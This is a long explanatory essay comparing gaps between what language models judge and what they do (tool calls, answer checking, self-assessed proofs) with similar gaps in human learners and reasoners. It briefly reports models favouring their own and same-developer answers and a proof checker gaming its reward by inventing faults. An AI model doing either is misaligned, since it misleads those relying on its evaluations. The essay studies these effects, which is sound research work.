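Qwen3-235B, an open model, has an instruct version, which answers directly, and a thinking version, which reasons first. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested both, along with 16 other models and variants, to see whether models can tell when a task requires outside tools and whether they act accordingly. For example, a model asked for the capital of France and today's weather there needs a weather service but should already know the capital.

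Their 1,076 tasks include 310 that need tools throughout, 398 that need none, such as translating or summarising a text, and 368 that mix the two. In one run, the model does not carry out the task and only names the tools it would need. In another, it does the task freely, and the researchers record which tools it calls. They define the directional gap as

(% of tasks judged rightly but acted on wrongly) − (% of tasks judged wrongly but acted on rightly)

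A positive gap means that the model judges better than it acts. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a model that gets both parts wrong every time also scores zero. These are the results for the two Qwen versions, in percent of tasks:

| Tasks and version | Both right | Only judgment right | Only action right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed, instruct | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
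| Tools needed, thinking | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
| Mixed, instruct | 0.27 | 3.80 | 8.15 | 87.77 | −4.35 |
| Mixed, thinking | 2.22 | 4.17 | 13.33 | 80.28 | −9.16 |
| No tools needed, instruct | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
| No tools needed, thinking | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |

On tasks that needed tools, the instruct version acted wrongly after 45% of its correct judgments, and the thinking version after only 4%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model turn correct judgments into the matching tool calls.

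The results on tasks that needed no tools suggest instead that the thinking version simply calls tools more readily. It recognised more often than the instruct version that it needed none (25% of tasks, against 8%), but after recognising this it still called a tool 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the instruct version. Overall, it called no tools in only 18% of these tasks, against 45% for the instruct version. Calling tools more readily would improve results on tasks that need them and worsen results on tasks that don't, which is what happened. The fall from +42.58 to +1.96 is therefore weak evidence that the thinking version follows its own judgment more closely.

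Reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way. Its gap fell from +10.00 to +3.87 when tasks needed tools but rose from +8.55 to +33.67 when they didn't. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap on tasks that needed tools, +44.51, even though it is a reasoning model. On mixed tasks, GPT-5 judged correctly 82% of the time but acted correctly only 9% of the time. For the newer GPT-5.5, the figures were 71% and 15%.

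An unnecessary tool call is not always a mistake. GPT-5.5 called tools it didn't need more often than GPT-5 did, yet it completed 87% of the tasks that required no tools, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Across the study, ten of the eleven models that made the most unnecessary calls completed more than 80% of these tasks, while six of the seven that made the fewest completed about 60%. People who can do a sum in their heads often use a calculator too, so an unnecessary call doesn't necessarily mean that a model misjudges its own abilities.

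### When checking improves faster than answering

A more capable model can also have a larger gap, if one of its abilities improves faster than the other. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for years on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. The questions had no answer key, so they wanted models to screen proposed answers. They first tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. From o3-mini through o4-mini to o3, accuracy rose faster at checking answers than at producing them. The strongest model, o3, answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged about 65% of answers correctly.

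The 65% is less impressive than it looks. In one sample of 500 answers from five models, only 65 were right, so a checker that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate. It is more informative to ask how differently a checker treats right and wrong answers. These counts follow from the study's published percentages:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
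| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 59 of 65 (91%) | 386 of 435 (89%) |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 63 of 65 (97%) | 378 of 435 (87%) |
| o3, simple prompt | 51 of 65 (78%) | 195 of 435 (45%) |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated checks, both must accept | 16 of 65 (25%) | 24 of 435 (6%) |

Claude and o3-mini accepted nearly every answer, while o3 was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The verification advantage therefore does grow, but checking was still unreliable, since even the strictest combination accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Of the unsolved questions, 144 had an answer that passed the screening. Human reviewers could check 91 of these and found that 10 had been answered correctly.

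Models' abilities to answer questions and to check answers don't always improve together. With a simple prompt, o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but answered questions worse. Models also overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Stronger models did so less, but the bias disappeared only when Nie and colleagues combined several kinds of check.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, which seems to be the opposite effect of size. On share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the facts and judged 73% of the statements correctly, a difference of 28 percentage points. The smaller GPT 5.4 mini produced 30% and judged 63% correctly, a difference of 33 points.

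Guessing can explain nearly all of this. If GPT 5.4 knew only the 45% of facts it could produce and guessed yes or no about the rest, it would judge 72.5% of statements correctly. The same calculation gives 65% for the mini version and comes within about one point of the measured figure for each of the three Gemini 3 models. These averages can still hide a real advantage on particular subjects. On the old basketball scores, GPT 5.4 judged 84% of statements correctly, compared with the 75% expected if it had guessed about the half it could not produce.

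GPT 5.4's score for producing these facts stayed at 45% with more reasoning effort. This is unsurprising, since facts such as the score of an old basketball game can't be worked out by reasoning. With more reasoning effort, the mini version accepted more statements, both true and false. It accepted 91% of the true ones, up from 71%, but its rejection rate for false ones fell from 54% to 43%.

Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts help reconcile the two studies, because the advantage in checking appeared only partway through training. If greater capability has a similar effect to further training, this advantage should first grow and then shrink on any given content. On very hard exam questions, o3-mini could barely produce or check answers, while o3 had gained some ability to check them. On recent share prices, the best models of 2026 could do both. A stronger model can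 therefore close the gap on one subject and open one on a harder subject.

### Training a model to check its own proofs

Reasoning training usually rewards correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer by faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, a model tended to call the proof correct even if a separate checker could easily find errors.

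They first trained the checker. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the checker earned more reward the closer its own score came to theirs. But it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the fault, so the researchers trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After they added this model's judgment to the reward, the average quality rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

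They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it, using the reward

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own score) × (quality of its assessment)

Most of the reward is for writing a good proof, but the model also gains by judging its own work honestly. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1. If the proof is worthless, the model earns 0.24 for giving it a 0 and correctly explaining why, but nothing for giving it a 1.

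The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It had far more attempts than a contestant gets, since the researchers started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. Mathematicians graded the competition proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own checking. These results are good evidence that training aimed directly at both producing and checking proofs can narrow the gap between the two.

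Training a model only to solve problems or only to evaluate solutions may leave the other ability unchanged. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to evaluate solutions. The model's accuracy at solving problems from a mathematics competition hardly changed, rising from 77% to 78% on the 2024 problems and from 66% to 68% on the 2025 problems.

### Proof checkers outside the model

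DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and its checker is a language model that can make mistakes. The proof checker in Lean, a programming language, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Nie and colleagues mention Lean as a potentially more powerful checker for particular fields, but did not use it because their questions range from mathematics to science fiction.

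Lean has checked AI systems' proofs of several major theorems, all produced in 2026. This is excellent evidence that the proofs are correct, but it doesn't show whether the models could have recognised this without Lean. A model that works with Lean can submit a faulty step, receive an error message and try again. Together, the model and Lean then check the work reliably, even if the model alone would have accepted the faulty step.

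Lean also needs a formal statement of the theorem, and someone has to check that it means what mathematicians intended. Most concepts used to test for these gaps have no such statement. For example, no program can settle whether a worried boyfriend shows naive cynicism, although one could count the syllables of a haiku.

### Which gaps have tests on recent models

The newest models tested differ from gap to gap. Researchers have tested models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on whether they use what they know about other people's knowledge. Li and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 on judging when to use tools, and Davidson and colleagues tested models up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on recalling and recognising facts. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro endorse their own output, and Gu and colleagues tested models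 up to GPT-5 on their stories.

The evidence for the gap between defining a concept and applying it is the oldest, because the Potemkin benchmark apparently has no results for 2026 models. Reasoning training has advanced a great deal since R1, so R1's results are a poor guide to how often a current model would misapply a concept it can define.

Some comparisons are also becoming harder to make. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, for example, so outside researchers can't compare its answers with and without reasoning.

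## How people's knowledge, explanations and actions come apart

Mancoridis and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people who can define a concept will rarely misapply it. Psychologists have studied related failures in people for about a century. The psychologists' tasks and scoring differ from those used with models, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the studies show which gaps are common in people and what makes them smaller.

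### Passing physics without understanding motion

When a heavy truck hits a small car, each pushes on the other with the same force, as Newton's third law implies. A student who can recite the law may still answer that the truck pushes harder. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) included a question about such a collision in the *Force Concept Inventory*, a well-known physics test whose questions need no calculation.

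Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, gave an earlier test of this kind, along with a companion mathematics test, to nearly 1,500 students at Arizona State University. An ordinary introductory course improved scores by only 14%. Four professors taught the same course in very different ways, one with many demonstrations and another by solving many problems, but their students gained equally little. Even students who earned an A averaged only about 75% on questions Halloun and Hestenes considered elementary.

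The grades came almost entirely from exams full of physics problems, so the study compares solving problems with answering simple questions about motion. It did not check whether students could state Newton's laws. Hestenes and colleagues believed students had coped by memorising isolated fragments. This is plausible, but neither test measures memorisation.

In interviews, students repeated their wrong written answers, usually had reasons for them and were not easily talked out of them. They were consistently applying a different theory of motion, not making slips. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables would make the same kind of error.

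Many later studies found the same thing. The way physics is taught also makes a difference. In a 1998 survey of about 6,500 students, Richard Hake calculated how much of the possible improvement each course achieved. Conventional courses averaged 23%, while courses in which students worked on questions in class and got immediate feedback averaged 48%.

### Solutions that people know but do not use

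In *The Aims of Education*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained about "inert ideas", which pupils take in but never use. Gick and Holyoak (1980) produced such ideas in the laboratory in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue it passed through. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Under 10% of students found it unaided.

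Other students first memorised three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes over them. The general divides the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. Eleven of 12 students solved the tumour problem after a hint that one of the stories might help. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did.

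Forgetting can't explain the difference, because both groups had written out the fortress story from memory and recalled about 33 of its 43 statements. The hint did not identify the right story or explain how to use it. Most students who didn't get the hint said they had never thought of using the stories, which is not very surprising, because they had memorised them for what looked like a separate memory experiment.

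The groups were very small, but other evidence supports the result. In another experiment, 37 students memorised only the fortress story, and 43% solved the problem before the hint and 76% after it. Pedone (2001) reports that typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with one, and a further 50% solve it after a hint.

People also use what they know more often when the content is familiar. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use earlier examples without prompting, but do so much less when the example comes from another field. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people picked up useful analogies unprompted if they encountered them while a problem was still unsolved.

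In a different test of inert knowledge, people ran a simulated jeans factory. In *Hilft Wissen bei der Identifikation und Kontrolle eines komplexen ökonomischen Systems?* (roughly, "does knowledge help in understanding and controlling a complex economic system?"), Renkl, Gruber and colleagues (1994) compared 18 advanced business students with 17 students of psychology and education. Everyone first reviewed the basic economics and passed a test on it, then explored the simulation for half an hour before setting the factory's output and prices month by month.

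The business students earned an average of 401,000 marks and the novices 804,000. But when both groups then had to explain to an imaginary person how to make a profit, the business students gave better explanations. The quality of people's explanations was not clearly related to their profits in either group.

Individual profits varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 14,000 to 790,000 marks. The study is therefore weak evidence that training in economics does harm, but better evidence that people who explained the factory well did not always manage it well. Renkl and colleagues suggest that teaching with realistic problems would help, but their experiment did not test this.

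### Trained people and the bank teller

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people how probable it was that Linda is a bank teller, and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

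P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Most people nevertheless considered it more probable, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

| People | Task | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates without statistics | Rank eight statements | 89% |
| Graduate students with at least one statistics course | Rank eight statements | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science | Rank eight statements | 85% |
| Undergraduates | Rate the two statements | 82% |
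| Graduate students with several statistics courses | Rate the two statements | 36% |
| Undergraduates | Choose which statement to bet on | 56% |

Training helped a great deal when people saw only the two statements, but it made no difference when the statements were hidden among six others. Expertise in the subject did not help. In 91% of cases, physicians judged an unlikely symptom less probable than the same symptom combined with a likely one.

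Nobody tested beforehand whether these people knew the rule. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from interviews that even untrained people generally accept it in the abstract. But when they showed undergraduates a correct and an incorrect argument about Linda, 65% preferred the incorrect one, which was that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, so some of them may not have firmly grasped the rule. The physicians are a better example of people failing to use what they know. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted a further group of 24 physicians with their mistakes, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

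Critics often object that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this in the medical problems, and 60 of 62 physicians said they had not read the symptoms that way. Other critics argue that words like "probable" and "and" have everyday meanings that make some of the answers reasonable.

Changing the content of the question can greatly reduce the error. When people judged whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% broke the rule by choosing the second. This fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, because age no longer seemed to explain the heart attack. Asking how many people out of 100 fit each description also reduces the error.

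Researchers have replicated the fallacy many times, though its size varies. Real payments made little difference in one of Tversky and Kahneman's gambling tasks, where 65% chose the worse bet for money and 62% chose it hypothetically. However, *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found significantly fewer errors on the Linda problem when people were paid small sums for correct answers, and fewer still when they could discuss the question.

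### Running a factory without being able to explain it

People can also do a task without being able to answer questions about it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied this with simple computer simulations. In one, the player runs a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to hire. The factory follows a formula that the player never sees:

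*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

Here *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, and *P* is the output in thousands of tons, which stays between 1 and 12. If the factory last produced 6,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers, it produces 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 thousand tons. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moves the result up or down by 1,000 tons. The player tries to keep output at a target such as 9,000 tons.

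Practice made people better at controlling these simulations but not at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud as they worked. Talking aloud without instruction had no effect.

In some of these experiments, the people who controlled the factory best gave the worst answers to questions about it. Psychologists took this as a sign of two competing ways of learning, one of them unconscious. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) suggested the simpler explanation that good players keep the factory near its target and so rarely see how it behaves far from that target, while the questions cover its whole range.

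Their first experiment, with 38 students, partly confirmed this. In the second half of the task, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different situations (*r* = −0.40), and those who had seen more situations answered more questions correctly (*r* = 0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Limited experience can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment, players whose target changed saw more situations but answered fewer questions correctly than players whose target stayed the same.

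The students in the first experiment could also report some of what they knew. They answered an average of 5 out of 12 questions correctly, whereas guessing would have given 3 at most. The idea that good control goes with poor answers has therefore not held up well. A more modest finding has held up, and the review by Dienes and Berry (1997) concludes that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe how they make their decisions. Their goal also matters, because in later experiments with a similar task, people could state the rule if they were trying to find a pattern instead of reach a target.

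### Zips, climate change and bicycles

People also overestimate how well they can explain things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question about how each worked and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The drop was smaller for facts such as national capitals, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts and in children.

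A high rating expresses only confidence, so the drop in ratings does not show that people succeed at one task and fail at another. Part of the drop may also come from how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a speaker works may just want to know how to connect a phone to it, and finds that people rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil reduced this problem by first showing participants examples of shallow and deep understanding.

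The international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* found that more than 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% chose both the correct definition and the correct explanation. Each question offered only three options, which made the test easier than writing an explanation.

*The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) tested people's knowledge of bicycles. Participants made frequent and serious mistakes, such as believing that the chain goes around both wheels, which would make a bicycle almost impossible to steer. Bicycle experts also made mistakes, though fewer. Some people made mistakes even with a real bicycle in front of them, so the mistakes can't all have been failures of memory.

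In a plain-language account of the work, Lawson mentions the idea that people use the world as an "outside memory". Cyclists have little reason to remember where the chain goes if they can look at the bicycle whenever it matters. They can also ride well without knowing, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well they understand riding.

### Wrong reasons for one's own actions

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier reported an experiment in which people had to tie together two strings that hung too far apart to reach at once. They could solve the problem by tying a weight to one string and swinging it. Many people found this solution after the experimenter pretended to brush against a string by accident and set it moving. According to Gick and Holyoak, they rarely reported being aware of the hint unless they had reached the solution in stages. By contrast, most of the people who solved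 the tumour problem after memorising the fortress story said that the story had helped.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many cases like Maier's in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people explain their own behaviour using common theories about why people act, rather than by observing their own thought processes. In their best-known experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied its influence when asked.

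In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good. Position would then determine the order of the comparisons, but the shoppers would still have chosen by apparent quality, as they said. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the shoppers explained their choices falsely than it first appears.

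Other critics accepted that people sometimes misreport their reasons but denied that they generally do. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something. Asking people earlier should therefore narrow the gap between their explanations and their actions. Claude, too, was asked afterwards how it had added 36 and 59 when it gave its schoolbook account.

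### Children who use pronouns they misunderstand

Children usually understand words before they can say them, but Petra Hendriks has written about exceptions. In one of her examples, Dutch- and English-speaking children of five or six often accept "The elephant is hitting him" as a description of a picture in which an elephant is hitting itself. Yet when they describe such pictures themselves, they generally use "him" and "himself" correctly.

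Hendriks thinks this happens because listening requires an extra step. A speaker who means that the elephant is hitting itself only has to choose "himself", but a listener who hears "him" has to work out that the speaker would have said "himself" to mean that. Young children may not do this quickly enough. In line with this, Hendriks and colleagues found that slower speech helped children who made the mistake. They also found that a clearer context greatly improved children's understanding.

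Some researchers doubt that the gap is real. Anastasia Conroy and colleagues argued in 2009 that many of the experiments had made the wrong interpretation unusually tempting, and in their own better-balanced experiments children mostly rejected it. So part of the gap comes from how the children were tested. If some of it is real, these children can produce a sentence that they would misunderstand coming from someone else. West and colleagues describe something similar in language models.

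### Gaps with little evidence in people

People often fail to use a solution they know until someone gives them a hint. They also often do something well but explain it badly, or overestimate what they could explain. But the studies rarely measure how often the same person states a rule correctly and then misapplies it, which the Potemkin benchmark measures in models.

Gick and Holyoak's experiments come closest, because they checked that people could recall the fortress story before counting how many used it. However, students who were given no hint had to notice for themselves that the story was relevant. A question about whether a poem is a haiku already gives such a hint, because it names the concept.

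There is even less evidence on whether people recognise an example they have just written. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 22 students came up with the idea of dividing the army on their own. Only nine of them (41%) then used it on the tumour problem, although they were told that the fortress problem might help and that they could look back at their answers. When the researchers supplied the general's solution, 76% of students used it. The students' own solutions were mixed in with other suggestions, about three per person. This experiment also tested whether students could transfer an idea, not whether they could recognise it.

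Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested something closer to a model rejecting its own answer in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. Later, the researchers showed each person one of their arguments as if it were someone else's. Among people who didn't notice that the argument was their own, more than half rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so some of these rejections corrected mistakes.

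Those problems were difficult, and many of the original answers were wrong. A matched human baseline for the incoherence test would need easier material. For example, people could write several haiku and several poems that narrowly break the form, then judge them a week later without knowing who wrote them. People would probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-4o did, but this is an untested guess.

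## When incoherence is evidence of missing understanding

A gap is evidence that understanding is missing only to the extent that those who lack understanding show it more often than those who have it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to understand the haiku or not, and the model then defines the haiku correctly but misclassifies a poem. If 40% of models that lack understanding would do this, and 10% of models that have it, the probability that understanding is missing becomes

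0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%

If 30% of models that understand the haiku would make the same mistake, the probability rises only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%.

| Gap rate without understanding | Gap rate with understanding | Probability it is missing, after a gap | Probability it is missing, after no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

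In the bottom row, the tester learns nothing from a gap, although gaps are common. Several gaps are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Two independent gaps in the top row would raise the probability to 94%. But if a model misclassifies ten poems because it miscounts syllables, the last nine errors add little evidence to the first.

Teachers know from experience roughly how often students can explain an idea but fail to apply it, both among students who understand the idea and among those who don't. Nobody can sort language models into the same two groups, because people disagree about whether any models understand. Researchers therefore have to use the rates for people, or work out what could cause such a gap in a model that does understand.

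### Does a correct definition rule out misunderstanding in people?

Mancoridis and colleagues argue against using tests designed for people to judge whether models understand a concept, because they consider human misunderstandings "predictable and sparse" and think models misunderstand in different ways. On their view, a correct definition is evidence that a person understands a concept, but not that a model does.

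The physics students who kept applying the same wrong theory of motion fit this description, but beginning programmers fit it less well. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) distinguishes an error, a single mistake about what a program does, from a misconception, a mistaken mental model that leads to errors. Students can hold several notions of a concept at once, some correct and some not. In programming, these notions may be fragile attempts to make sense of a program, unlike the firm beliefs common in physics. A student with two notions of a loop could explain it with one and predict a program's output with the other, which would look much like a language model's incoherence.

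People also understand concepts differently even when nobody has taught them wrongly. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites decades of research in which people differed markedly in how they defined concepts and what they counted as examples. The keystone framework assumes that each concept has a single correct interpretation, which fits Pareto optimality much better than naive cynicism.

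Even if misunderstandings are few, a correct definition may not rule them out, because pupils can memorise it. Suppose 60% of a class understand what a haiku is, and all of those pupils can define it. If a tenth of the others have memorised the definition, the probability that a pupil who gives it understands the concept is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.04), or about 94%. If half of the others have, the probability is 75%. The definition is a true keystone only if no pupil who lacks understanding has memorised it.

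The assumption is probably false if taken literally. A weaker version is plausible: a correct definition is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model, because a model has had far more definitions to learn from. This supports the paper's warning that exams written for people may be poor tests of models, but it does not show that a model lacks a concept whenever it defines the concept correctly and misapplies it.

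The framework also classifies the same behaviour differently in people and models. Mancoridis and colleagues write that humans "by construction" cannot show potemkin understanding. A person who defines the haiku and then misjudges poems is taken to show that the definition was not a keystone, whereas a model that does the same is said to have potemkin understanding. A researcher who tests only models will therefore never discover that a supposed keystone is faulty.

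### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

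To tell such cases apart, psychologists try to remove whatever might be preventing success. Babies drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it longer, as if surprised. They seem to know that objects fall, so they may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn language.

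Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence so that the terms apply to models without assuming that models know things as people do. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it.

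Researchers accept that people can succeed at a task without the underlying competence, or fail despite having it. With language models, according to Millière and Rathkopf, they almost always use this distinction between performance and competence to discount successes and rarely to excuse failures. Some critics have also used it to dismiss the models as irrelevant to linguistic theory. Millière considers that conclusion premature in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

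### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf regard this uneven treatment as a sign of anthropocentric bias, judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. One of the two forms they describe, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. This ignores other causes of failure. For example, a test meant to measure only sensitivity to grammar may also require the model to report a judgement.

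Too little computation can also cause failure. In one example, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and an experimental model had to identify what. The model, which processes a question in repeated internal rounds, favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. It wrote no reasoning between rounds, so the improvement came from the extra computation alone.

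One mechanism can also interfere with another that works. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network developed a general method, but the answers it had memorised continued to worsen its results on new sums until further training removed them. Queloz and Beckmann explain GPT-4o's failed rhyme in a similar way.

Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf's view would judge Claude's way of adding 36 and 59, which differs from the one taught in schools, by whether it works for a wide range of sums. A table of memorised answers would not count as competence, because it would be useless for any sum it didn't contain.

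This reasoning can excuse failures too easily, since some obstacle can always be found. A dispute about analogies shows the risk. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then scrambled the order of the alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

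This excuse works only if counting is separate from reasoning by analogy, as Millière and Rathkopf treat it. They note that people must also keep track of positions, but can look back at the scrambled alphabet while they do it. If counting is the obstacle, the models should recover when they get help with counting alone. If they don't, the excuse becomes much less convincing, as it did for Nim.

### Successes need the same scrutiny

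Millière and Rathkopf think testers should not take a model's successes at face value, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Success and failure are both evidence, but further tests could overturn what either one suggests. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists some of these wrong reasons: a model may have memorised the answer, retrieved something similar, or exploited a shortcut in the test.

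The calculation at the start of this section also applies to successes. A correct answer is strong evidence of understanding only if a model without understanding would rarely give it. Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that researchers have rarely put claims about image-recognition networks to such tests. The networks recognise objects about as well as people do, but this is weak evidence that they do it in the same way.

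By this standard, asking a language model to define the haiku is not a severe test, because the model could pass by recalling a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues are right about that. They disagree with Millière and Rathkopf mainly about what to conclude when the model then misapplies the definition.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat this as a search for the best explanation. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests, understanding is no longer the best explanation of the good results. The student may have cheated, or may have memorised the answers to questions the tutor reused.

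The example is convincing because the student fails everywhere else. A few failures are easier to reconcile with understanding, in both people and models. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even after a tester changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash.

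Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a familiar pattern triggers the answer too quickly in both cases, though people may be less easily fooled by the changed riddle. If so, neither mistake shows an inability to reason. The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the models noticed the change when asked who had died.

### Inflated human standards

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of defining mental abilities in human-centred terms and exaggerating how well people exercise them. In some comparisons, people took tests with members of their own species while chimpanzees took them with humans, or people sat in a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked such differences because they assumed people's success did not depend on help from their surroundings.

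Buckner also describes experiments on choice blindness. People choose between options, and the experimenter then distracts them and hands them one they did not choose. When asked to justify their choice, most give reasons for the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. Their explanations can't describe why they chose that option, because they chose a different one. If a model gave such an explanation, some readers would take it as a sign that its explanations were empty.

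Buckner discusses networks that recognise images and play games, and explicitly leaves language aside. The warning still applies to research on gaps, because West and colleagues assumed that people would answer nearly perfectly when they could have measured how well people did. People often fall well short of perfection when tested. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) tested people on Slovene questions about what speakers imply. They averaged about 85%, and the standard deviation between individuals reached 16 percentage points on one type of question. A model that scored 80% would be about five points behind the average person, but 20 points behind if human answers were assumed to be perfect.

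None of this establishes that people's gaps are as common as models' gaps.

### Giving people and models the same chance

Differences in preparation can also create an apparent gap between people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues (2022) in which people beat language models at sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "The dogs that the cat that the boy feeds chases bark", where it is hard to match each verb to its subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task.
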